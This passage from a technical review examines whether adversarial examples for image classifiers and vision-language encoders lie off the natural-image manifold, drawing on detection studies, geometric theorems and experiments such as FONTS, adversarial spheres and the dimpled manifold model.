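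With a budget of 8 levels and ten steps, the attacks on CLIP's image embeddings were very easy to detect. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 99.7% for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Detection was much harder when the attack on ALBEF or TCL targeted the fused representation instead of the image encoder's output. The nearest-neighbour score uses only the image encoder, and its AUC fell to 52% for ALBEF on ImageNet. For TCL on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the AUC was 33%, so the attacked images usually looked more typical than clean ones. Mahalanobis distance did better on ALBEF, with an AUC of 81% on ImageNet.

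Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attacks tailored to the detector. The attacker included the score in the objective but computed it with a different batch of clean images from the one used for detection. The AUCs on Flickr30k, for attacks on the image encoder, changed as follows:

| Model | Nearest-neighbour distance | LID |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 100.0% → 67.8% | 98.5% → 83.8% |
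| CLIP with a vision transformer | 100.0% → 61.2% | 99.4% → 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% → 51.4% | 95.0% → 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% → 51.3% | 90.9% → 77.2% |

The paper describes GeoDetect as robust to these attacks. That claim is reasonable for LID on COCO, another captioned collection, where the AUC stayed between 84% and 93%, but it is hard to reconcile with the nearest-neighbour results. Those were close to chance for ALBEF and TCL on Flickr30k and between 68% and 75% on COCO. Evading the detector may make an attack less damaging, which the AUC does not measure. But the large drops in AUC show that most of the distance from clean data was not essential to the attack.

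### Whether the findings conflict

Sabour and colleagues call adversarial representations inliers, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call them off-manifold. The two papers studied different attacks, at different layers, with different tests:

| Study | Attack | Representation tested | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Match a guide | Late layers of CaffeNet | Gaussian and angles around the guide | Inlier |
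| Sabour and colleagues | Change the label, or take one sign step | FC7 of CaffeNet | Gaussian around a natural image | Poorer fit |
| Dong and colleagues | Change the label, many steps | Last convolutional layer | Gaussian for each class | Mostly outliers |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | Gain neighbours of a wrong class | All layers of a small network | Labels of neighbours | Wrong label, usually with low credibility |
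| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Disrupt the embedding | Image encoder's output | Distances from clean data | Outlier, much less so after tailoring |

The most important difference is the attack. GeoDetect's mathematical analysis assumes the attacker pushes an embedding as far as possible from its clean distribution, as in a feature-disruptive attack, so an unusual embedding is expected. A feature adversary is instead optimized to match a real photograph's representation. Both findings can be correct, but neither shows that adversarial representations in general are on or off the manifold.

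The difference between the tests leaves some doubt about the older result. GeoDetect found the excess in directions where clean embeddings hardly vary. Sabour and colleagues' Gaussian, with its 15 reference points, gives all such directions the same variance and would largely miss such a deviation. A feature adversary rarely matches its guide exactly, and its objective does not push the remaining difference toward natural directions. A Mahalanobis distance based on many clean images might show that feature adversaries are mild outliers.

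Modern guide-matching attacks on CLIP encoders, such as Jia and colleagues', would suit this test because GeoDetect's scores already exist for CLIP. Slightly altered copies of the guides should serve as the natural comparison. If the attacked images scored no worse than those copies, the claim that they are inliers would be much better supported.

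## Whether the perturbed images leave the manifold in pixel space

To tell whether an image is natural in pixel space, one has to measure how far the image itself lies from natural images. Tests on activations or embeddings, including those of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, do not measure this distance.

If $\mathcal{M}$ is the manifold of natural images, the projection of an image $\tilde x$ is the closest point on it:

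$$\pi(\tilde x)=\arg\min_{x'\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert \tilde x-x'\rVert_2.$$

The distance to the manifold is then $\lVert\tilde x-\pi(\tilde x)\rVert_2$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to a natural image, this distance cannot exceed the length of $\eta$. A distance near zero means that the perturbation moved the image along the manifold, while a distance close to the length of $\eta$ means that it moved the image almost perpendicularly away from the manifold.

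Nobody can compute this projection for photographs. Researchers have instead used artificial images whose manifold they know, or approximated the manifold from examples.

### The definition of an on-manifold adversarial example

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, did both. They also defined what it would mean for an adversarial example to stay on the manifold. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability, under the real distribution of the data, that an image $x$ has the label $y$. For a natural image with label $y$, an on-manifold adversarial example is a perturbed version $\tilde x$, still on the manifold, for which the classifier $f$ gives

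$$f(\tilde x)\neq y,\quad\text{although}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

The condition on $p$ ensures that the true label stays the same. A series of small changes can turn a handwritten 5 into a 6, with a natural digit at every step. A network that classifies the final image as a 6 is correct. A small perturbation budget in pixel space normally prevents such a change of label, but a small movement along the manifold can change what an image shows.

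### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues built an artificial dataset, FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. Each image has 784 pixels, but six numbers determine the transformation. For a given letter and font, the natural images therefore form a six-dimensional surface in 784-dimensional space.

They attacked small convolutional networks with an l-infinity attack like that of Mądry and colleagues, using a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. They then searched over the six numbers for the natural letter closest to each attacked image. Almost every time, the search led back to the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was nearly orthogonal to the manifold.

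No such formula exists for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image by the flat subspace that passes through the image and 50 of its nearest neighbours. The perturbations were again almost perpendicular to this subspace. Under a slightly different approximation, attacked images were also clearly further from the approximated manifold than clean test images were, on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

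Random noise would give nearly the same result, however, because so few directions lie along the manifold. On FONTS, a random perturbation would move an image away from the six-dimensional surface by about 99.6% of the perturbation's length. With a 50-dimensional subspace, the figure is still about 97%. The experiment is good evidence that these adversarial examples leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more than harmless noise of the same size would.

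Two details of the method may also have favoured a finding of orthogonality. First, the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. If it had kept raising the loss, the images might have picked up more features of the wrong letter, as Papernot and McDaniel suspected of BIM. Second, the projection on FONTS kept the letter and the font fixed. If a perturbation made the strokes look like those of a different font, that change would count as leaving the manifold, so the distance to the whole manifold may be smaller than the measured distance.

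### Why the perturbations are nearly orthogonal

A simple linear classifier shows how this can happen without any tendency towards unnatural images. Suppose each image has 101 pixels. The first varies across images, and the other 100 are always mid-grey. The label is "light" if the first pixel is brighter than mid-grey and "dark" otherwise. If we measure pixels relative to mid-grey, the 100 constant pixels are zero, so training leaves their weights at their initial values, as with the always-black corner pixel. Suppose these weights are +1 or −1 at random, and the first pixel's weight is 1.

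An image whose first pixel is 0.3 has a score of 0.3, and the classifier correctly calls it light. To bring the score to zero along the manifold, an attacker has to change the first pixel by 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels, which produces an image that really is on the border between light and dark. If the attacker can change all 101 pixels, each needs to move against the sign of its weight by only 0.3/101, or about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level.

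This perturbation has a length of 0.0299, but its component along the manifold is only 0.003. The closest natural image has a first pixel of 0.297, almost the same as the original's. No single constant pixel influences the score more than the first pixel does, but together the 100 constant pixels make the score's slope ten times as steep off the manifold as along it.

Stutz and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose a network classifies natural images so well that its expected loss $g$ is the same for all of them near $x$. Moving from $x$ to a neighbouring natural image then does not change the loss, so for every direction $t$ along the manifold,

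$$t^\top\nabla g(x)=0.$$

The gradient is orthogonal to the manifold, and an attack that follows it has to leave.

This holds exactly only at the starting point and only for a plain gradient step. Taking signs can reintroduce movement along the manifold. Suppose an image has four pixels and the only natural change is to brighten them all equally. The gradient (3, −1, −1, −1) is orthogonal to that change because its entries add up to zero, but its sign vector (1, −1, −1, −1) has a component along that direction equal to half the vector's length. The effect is probably much smaller in real images, because the manifold has few dimensions compared with the number of pixels.

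### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues looked for adversarial examples on the manifold by perturbing the numbers that generate an image instead of its pixels. For FONTS, these numbers were the transformation parameters. For the other datasets, they trained a separate generative model for each class and perturbed the latent code.

On-manifold adversarial examples were found, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes tended to be meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary perturbations looked like noise.

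Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on sets of between 250 and 40,000 images. As the error on clean test images fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. The link between test error and on-manifold success was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the kind of mistakes a network makes on new natural data, which the attacker has found by searching.

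They also tested CelebA, a collection of face photographs, reduced to 56 by 48 pixels. On-manifold attacks again succeeded less often as test error fell, but most of the images were not very realistic because the generative models were not good enough. The evidence for photographs is therefore much weaker than for letters.

The label condition is another weak point. Stutz and colleagues used a separate generative model for each class, so a perturbed 5 always came from the model for 5s. But that model might occasionally produce an image that looks more like a 6.

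Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by using images whose true label a program can recompute. Their 60-by-60-pixel images show curves that either cross themselves or do not. A ResNet-34 trained on about 66 million of these images reached 98.75% accuracy, which a pixel attack that was very hard to see reduced to 12.86%. When they instead attacked the numbers that generate the curves, accuracy never fell below 94.8% at any of the nine strengths they tried.

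The on-manifold attack added about 4 percentage points of error, compared with 86 for the pixel attack. Larger on-manifold attacks added less error because they often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. The remaining mistakes tended to involve curves close to the true boundary, which people also find ambiguous. The search may have missed other on-manifold errors, but the gap is large, and Kindermans and Staats had an exact manifold and exact labels.

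### Errors on high-dimensional spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as "Adversarial Spheres", reports the opposite result. The data are points in a 500-dimensional space, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere a point belongs to. A point stays on its sphere, and keeps its true label, as long as its distance from the centre does not change.

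After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues then moved points by gradient steps that raised the network's loss, rescaling each point to its original length after every step. This attack found errors, all exactly on the manifold. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

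Errors can be this rare and yet this close because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, a random point's coordinate in any fixed direction is typically only about $1/\sqrt{500}=0.045$. Almost all of the sphere therefore lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. If the errors fill a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface, the edge of the cap is only about 0.10 from the equator, so most points are near an error. A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors furthest away on average. With an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is still only 0.23.

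This refutes the claim that adversarial examples have to lie off the manifold. It is weaker evidence about images, because each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off it. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that a class of CIFAR-10 images has about 20 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. On a 20-dimensional version of the spheres, with an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error could be as large as about 0.52, or half the radius. Gilmer and colleagues' attack also found no errors in the cases they tried with fewer than 100 dimensions.

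In Gilmer and colleagues' work, as in Stutz and colleagues' experiments with letters, errors on the manifold became rarer as the network learned the task better. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose form suited the task better, on the same 50 million points, and it learned a boundary with no errors.

### The likelihood of attacked images

For photographs, researchers have more often estimated an image's probability under a model of natural images. *PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) used a PixelCNN, which assigns each pixel value a probability based on the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole image.

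Song and colleagues trained the model on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied it to images attacked with a budget of 8 levels. The model typically gave the attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than clean images. This gap reflects small changes in many pixels. Each image has 3,072 values, and lowering the probability of each by less than 0.25% is enough to make their product a thousand times smaller.

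The difference was easiest to detect for FGSM and BIM, and smaller for the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, another attack designed to minimize the perturbation. But random noise with the same budget also lowered the likelihood, and it harmed the network's accuracy less. As with the projections, the evidence shows that attacked images are unusual, but noisy images that the network classifies well are unusual too.

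Likelihood is also an unreliable test of whether an image is natural. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model, including PixelCNNs, on CIFAR-10. The models gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) confirms this for a PixelCNN and reports the same failure for one trained on Fashion-MNIST, which gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Song and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

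Part of the reason may be that the point of highest density in a high-dimensional distribution can be unlike typical samples from it. Samples from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions almost always lie about 55 units from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) similarly found that the images to which diffusion models assigned the highest density were often blurry or looked like cartoons, even when the training data contained no such images.

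A high likelihood therefore cannot show that an image is on the manifold. This problem affects Song and colleagues' result less, because they compared perturbed images with clean ones from the same collection, and noise makes neighbouring pixels harder to predict. Their result does not hold for every attack, though. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirms that PGD normally lowers the likelihood, but also describes an attack that changes the label while raising the likelihood above that of the original photograph. The resulting images may have been closer to the manifold than ordinary adversarial examples, or the attack may only have exploited the model's tendency to assign high likelihoods to certain unnatural images.

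Song and colleagues also used their finding to build a defence that slightly changes each image to make it more probable before classifying it. An attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced accuracy under this defence to 9% with a budget of about 8 levels.

### Measurements with diffusion models

Diffusion models offer a measure that does not depend on the absolute likelihood. They estimate the score, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, which points in the direction that increases an image's probability fastest. Suppose the data lie on a flat surface, blurred by Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. At a distance δ from the surface, the score points straight back towards it and has length $\delta/\sigma^2$, so in this simple case a longer score means a greater distance.

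Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured the length of the score for CIFAR-10 images under a version of PGD. It rose steadily as the budget increased from 0 to 8 levels, as expected if larger perturbations lead further from the manifold. However, they used only one batch of images. The score can also be small for unnatural images, since it is zero wherever the density peaks, even at one of Karczewski and colleagues' blurry images.

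How far an attacked image moves when a diffusion model cleans it is not a reliable measure of its distance from the manifold, because the cleaned image may be natural but is not the closest natural image. In Liu and Wei's *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), PGD moved CIFAR-10 images an average l2 distance of 1.08 from the originals, and after cleaning they were 3.64 from the originals. The model had replaced the perturbation with larger changes, most of which depended on the random noise it adds during cleaning.

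Liu and Wei kept the model's internal noise fixed, which let them see how the model changed the perturbation itself. The model shrank a random perturbation to about a quarter of its length. It shrank the perturbation most in directions where the density falls off steeply, which lead off the manifold, and largely preserved movement along the manifold.

*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses the derivative of the score to separate directions along the manifold from directions that lead away from it. A better measurement would use such a method to calculate what share of a perturbation's squared length lies along the manifold of real photographs. Comparing PGD perturbations with random noise of the same length would then show whether adversarial perturbations are any less natural than noise, which the existing measurements leave unclear.

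### Where feature adversaries fall

No published study appears to have measured how far feature adversaries lie from the manifold in pixel space. The pixel budget limits this distance but does not guarantee that they stay on the manifold. With a budget of 10 levels and CaffeNet's 154,587 input values, the perturbation can have an l2 norm of up to 15.4, whereas two unrelated photographs that differ by 0.25 at every pixel are about 98 apart.

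Sabour and colleagues' evidence that the representations are inliers also does not show that the perturbed images stay on the manifold in pixel space. FC7 has only 4,096 activations, so at any image, tiny pixel changes in more than 150,000 independent directions leave FC7 unchanged to a first approximation. Natural images vary in far fewer directions. Adding a faint pattern along these 150,000 directions to the guide photograph could therefore produce an image that is off the manifold but has almost exactly the guide's representation.

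The concentric spheres are an exact case of this. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a classifier that uses only some of a point's coordinates. An attacker can keep those fixed and scale up the others until the point moves from the inner sphere to the outer one. If the attacker stopped halfway, the point would lie between the spheres, where there are no data, but every feature the classifier uses would be unchanged.

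Even a generative model's encoder cannot reliably show whether an image is on the manifold. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) applies Sabour and colleagues' idea to such encoders, changing a source image so that it receives nearly the same latent code as a guide image. The code is then typical of natural data and decodes to something like the guide, but the attacked image still looks like the source. A projection therefore has to search for the code whose decoded image is closest in pixels to the attacked image, as Stutz and colleagues did on FONTS, rather than rely on the encoder alone.

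The argument for orthogonality does not carry over to feature adversaries, because it assumes that the attack's objective stays constant along the manifold. This is roughly true of the loss on the correct label, since a good classifier classifies all the nearby natural images correctly. But the distance to a guide's representation changes whenever the source changes in a way that affects the layer's output, such as a shift in position or lighting. The gradient can therefore have a component along the manifold, and feature adversaries might leave it at a shallower angle than label adversaries do. FONTS would be a good place to check this, with one letter as the source and another as the guide.

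Feature adversaries probably still leave the manifold in pixel space. A feature adversary on the manifold would be a natural photograph that looks just like a particular car but has the internal representation of a dog. A network that classifies most photographs correctly cannot make many such mistakes on natural data, yet Sabour and colleagues could produce a feature adversary from almost any pair of photographs. This reasoning is not conclusive, because the spheres show that errors can be extremely rare on a manifold and still lie close to every point. But that requires a manifold with hundreds of dimensions, and estimates for natural images are much lower.

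## Whether leaving the manifold explains adversarial examples

Even harmless camera noise takes a photograph off the manifold, so leaving it cannot be enough to fool a network. An explanation also has to show why networks respond so strongly to particular small steps away from natural data. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Natural images lie near a set with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels.
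2. Training corrects the network's errors only on and near that set.
3. The network therefore keeps large gradients in directions that lead off the set.
4. A small step in one of those directions changes the output.

Leaving the manifold cannot explain every adversarial example, because Gilmer and colleagues found some exactly on the manifold in their spheres dataset. It could still explain the ordinary ones, if large gradients do remain after training.

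### The space around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trace the problem to codimension, which is the number of input dimensions $D$ minus the dimension $q$ of the data manifold. To resist every perturbation of l2 length $r$, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius $r$ around the manifold. This tube has all $D$ dimensions, although the manifold has only $q$. Suppose training fixes the correct label within a ball of radius $r$ around each of $N$ training points. These balls cover at most the following share of the tube:

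$$\frac{\pi^{q/2}\,\Gamma\big(\frac{D-q}{2}+1\big)}{\Gamma\big(\frac{D}{2}+1\big)}\cdot\frac{r^{q}N}{\mathrm{vol}_q(\mathcal{M})}.$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and $\mathrm{vol}_q(\mathcal{M})$ is the size of the manifold. For a surface ($q=2$) with area $A$, the bound simplifies to $2\pi r^2N/(DA)$.

One of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's test datasets consists of two parallel squares, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart, with one class on each and 450 training points in all. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover both squares, but in a 500-dimensional space they fill at most 0.7% of the tube, the region within distance 1 of the squares. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on this data against perturbations of length up to 1 and still found adversarial examples with shorter perturbations. These examples became easier to find as the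 codimension rose.

A lack of training data off the manifold does not by itself make a classifier fragile, though. On the same squares, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, made no errors at any perturbation size tested, even though it has no more information about the surrounding space than the network does. A step in an unused dimension adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it cannot change which point is closest. Such a step can change a network's output, so the explanation has to involve how networks extend their predictions beyond the data.

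Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of gradient-based perturbations on a second dataset, two concentric circles. In the plane, 88% of perturbations were within 10 degrees of the perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 11% of random directions. But the perpendicular also leads straight to the other class, so any good attack should move in that direction. When they raised the codimension to 500, 93% of perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, but almost every random direction would be too.

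### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) suggest why training would produce large gradients off the manifold in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture the decision boundary between two classes as a thin metal sheet. Early in training, the sheet moves very close to the manifold. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. If the network's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, slight bends are enough to separate neighbouring images of different classes, which makes the network easier to train. The sheet ends up just above or below every natural image, so a small perturbation can move an image across it.

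With two or three input dimensions, Shamir and colleagues could plot the decision boundary and watch both phases. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50, which fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That fits their two-phase model, but the distance was already small before training, so in high dimensions the boundary moves less in the first phase than the low-dimensional plots suggest.

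Their measurements on real images include a comparison with random noise, which the experiments on FONTS and EMNIST lacked. They approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, then divided the length of each l2-limited PGD perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. They also restricted the attack to directions along the manifold and recorded how much larger the perturbation had to be.

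| Dataset | Manifold dimensions / input dimensions | Ratio for random noise | Ratio for PGD | Distance needed along the manifold, relative to unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 / 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 / 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 / 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than noise only on CIFAR-10. The distances show the same pattern. If the gradient were spread evenly over all directions, an attack confined to the manifold would have to go further by the factor in the noise column, because it has fewer directions to use. The measured factor is larger than this only on CIFAR-10. So most of the attack's strength comes from off-manifold directions, but mainly because there are so many of them. The results give little support to the stronger claim that networks are unusually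 sensitive to each of these directions.

The autoencoders' reconstruction error is also large compared with the adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an unrestricted attack needed an average perturbation of about 0.30. The paper reports an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, and even the mean squared error it reports would imply a distance of about 0.55. The natural images were therefore further from the approximate manifold than from their own adversarial versions.

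Still, the two parts of a perturbation looked different, as the model predicts. The larger, off-manifold part looked like noise. The small part along the manifold was often meaningful, such as dark strokes that began to open the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or blue colour over the grass beneath an aeroplane that the attack was turning into a ship.

### A theorem for flat data

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the argument for a simple case. The data lie on a flat subspace, which leaves $\ell=D-q$ directions that no training example uses. The network has $m$ hidden units and computes

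$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(w_i^\top x,\,0),$$

where the sign of $f(x)$ gives the class. Each weight in $w_i$ starts as a random number with variance $1/D$, and each $u_i$ is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ at random. Gradient descent trains the $w_i$ and leaves the $u_i$ fixed.

Every training step changes $w_i$ by a combination of training images, so the change always lies within the data's subspace. In the other $\ell$ directions the weights keep their random initial values for ever. The constant pixels in the earlier linear example behaved in the same way. Suppose $a$ of the hidden units are active (above zero) for a natural input. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the gradient that leads straight off the subspace then has a length of at least

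$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2\,m\,D}}.$$

If half the units are active and 90% of the directions are unused, this is about 0.47, whatever the size of the input.

A large gradient at one point does not guarantee that a small step will change the class, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that, with high probability, there is a perturbation $z$ off the subspace that flips the sign of $f$ and satisfies

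$$\lVert z\rVert_2\le 8\sqrt2\;|f(x)|\,\frac{m}{b}\sqrt{\frac{D}{\ell}},$$

where $b$ is the number of active units that push towards the other class. Only the length of $z$ depends on the image. Its direction is the same for all images of a class and exactly reversed for the other class.

This guarantee becomes useful only in very high dimensions. With a quarter of the units pushing the other way and 90% of directions unused, the bound is about 48 times the score. If the score and pixel values are both around 1, a CIFAR-10-sized image has a length of about 55, so the perturbation can be nearly as long as the image. For an ImageNet-sized image, it can be about an eighth as long. The proof also requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2D)$, which allows at most 8 hidden units at CIFAR-10's size and roughly 200 at ImageNet's. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their method of proof,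 and the bound on the gradient holds without it.

The best support for the mechanism comes from experiments that changed the initial weights. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on digits reduced to 32 dimensions. When they shrank the first layer's initial weights, both attacks off the subspace and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, while the size needed for attacks within the subspace hardly changed. This shows that weights left over from initialization can make a network fragile.

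Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, also shrinks the unused weights. With a step size $\eta$ and a penalty $\lambda$, it multiplies them by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps. Whether this matters in practice depends on the settings. Shamir and colleagues trained their MNIST network with $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0001$ for about 12,000 steps, which would shrink them by only about 1%. With both values ten times larger, the reduction would be about 70%.

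Real images do not lie exactly on a flat manifold either. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variation, and the remaining 5% is spread over more than 2,800 others. Training changes the weights in those 2,800 directions, but only weakly. Melamed and colleagues leave the case of curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Directions that real images use

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) found that the directions adversarial perturbations take also matter for classifying real images, which would not be expected if the perturbations relied only on leftover weights. The paper looked for the directions in which a network's decision boundaries curve most sharply, then reduced each image to its components along a chosen set of directions. Networks kept much of their accuracy with a fairly small number of the most curved directions, while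 the flattest ones were of little use.

Perturbations from FGSM and DeepFool were concentrated in the same directions, which were also useful for classification. Along one of them, a faint diamond pattern made a CIFAR-10 network label almost any image a frog. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to directions that carried little recognisable content, it needed much larger perturbations to fool the network.

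Removing the vulnerable directions therefore reduces accuracy. Shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. It also cut the success rate of existing DeepFool perturbations from 100% to 41.65%. But perturbations with ten times the norm, still small compared with the image, succeeded 88.30% of the time.

These results count against an explanation based only on unused directions. But they do not show that the perturbed images stay on the manifold, because a curved manifold can extend in a direction at one point and not at another. For example, a circle spans both dimensions of its plane, but moving from a point on the circle towards its centre leaves the circle.

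Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 with an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe for two classes, cats and guacamole. It has three steps:

1. Train a network to tell the two classes apart.
2. Perturb each cat until the network calls it guacamole, and each guacamole until the network calls it a cat.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images only, using the labels that the first network now gives them.

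Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet the new network classified unaltered test images with good accuracy. The faint perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to identify real objects, such as cats. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, meaning that they predict the label on natural data but small perturbations can reverse them.

Leftover weights alone would not produce this result. In the earlier example with one informative pixel and 100 constant ones, the new network would learn to associate a bright first pixel with the label "dark" and would also learn a pattern in the constant pixels. Unaltered images lack that pattern, so the network would tend to misclassify them.

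Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric explanation, which they regard as compatible with non-robust features. Suppose "up" is the direction that makes the first network more confident that an image shows a cat, and the network's boundary runs a small distance below the cats and above the guacamoles. The attack moves cats down and guacamoles up by twice that distance. If the new boundary follows the displaced images closely, it again passes just below the original cats and just above the original guacamoles. But they assume this close fit, and the explanation depends on it. A flat boundary halfway between the displaced groups would separate the new training set equally well, and the original images would then lie on the boundary, where the network would classify them no better than chance.

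Salvatore and colleagues accept the experimental result but argue that non-robust features are not the full explanation, because these features would not account for a broader change in robust networks, which assign each class to a set of inputs with far fewer dimensions.

### Untrained networks

If adversarial examples arise because training neglects the space around the data, networks without any training are a natural comparison. Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights and computed feature adversaries for it in the usual way. They tried plain random weights and orthonormal ones, which preserve distances better. The table shows how much of the original distance to the guide remained with a pixel budget of 10:

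| Layer | Trained | Orthonormal random | Plain random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Norm2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

At FC7, the attack worked as well on orthonormal random weights as on trained ones. With a budget of 25, all three versions came within about 5% of the original distance. Sabour and colleagues therefore suggest that the network's architecture may be enough to make feature adversaries possible.

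The earlier linear example supports the same conclusion, because its features could be random. With 4,096 features, 154,587 input values and a typical gap of 0.25 per feature, an exact match requires an average change of about 10 brightness levels. CaffeNet is not linear, so this figure may agree with the budget that worked partly by luck. But a late layer has far fewer activations than the image has pixels, so a small perturbation can plausibly control most of them.

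Melamed and colleagues review later proofs that small l2 perturbations can flip the output of random networks. Daniely and Shacham proved this in 2020 for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues removed that condition for two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper ones. These theorems concern a single output, whereas a feature adversary has to match thousands of activations.

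Random networks also have feature adversaries, so these adversaries cannot exist only because of what a network learns from natural images. This result is consistent with a weaker form of the manifold account, in which networks are sensitive to small perturbations before training and ordinary training fails to remove that sensitivity. A trained network could still be vulnerable for additional reasons. At Conv2, for example, training made the guide easier to imitate.

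### The size of a network's classes

Salvatore and colleagues study the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. Such a set has roughly 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while natural images have 10 to 20, and they base their explanation of adversarial examples on this difference. If the network's "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, they argue, every photograph of a dog must be close to it.

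The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the sampled inputs along their $j$-th main direction, the ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure equals 10 if the inputs vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others. It describes how widely the inputs spread, which is not quite the same as the dimension of the set. In the strict sense, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for almost any network, robust or not, because a network that is more than 90% confident about an image stays above 90% after a small enough change to any pixel.

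To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues model a class as a $q$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. If $R$ is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

$$\frac{D-q}{6}+\max\Big(0,\;\sqrt{q/6}-R\Big)^2.$$

Two random pixel values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The first term adds this up over the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second term is the distance that remains if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other dimensions. The first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, almost as much as the 512 between two random images, and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one.

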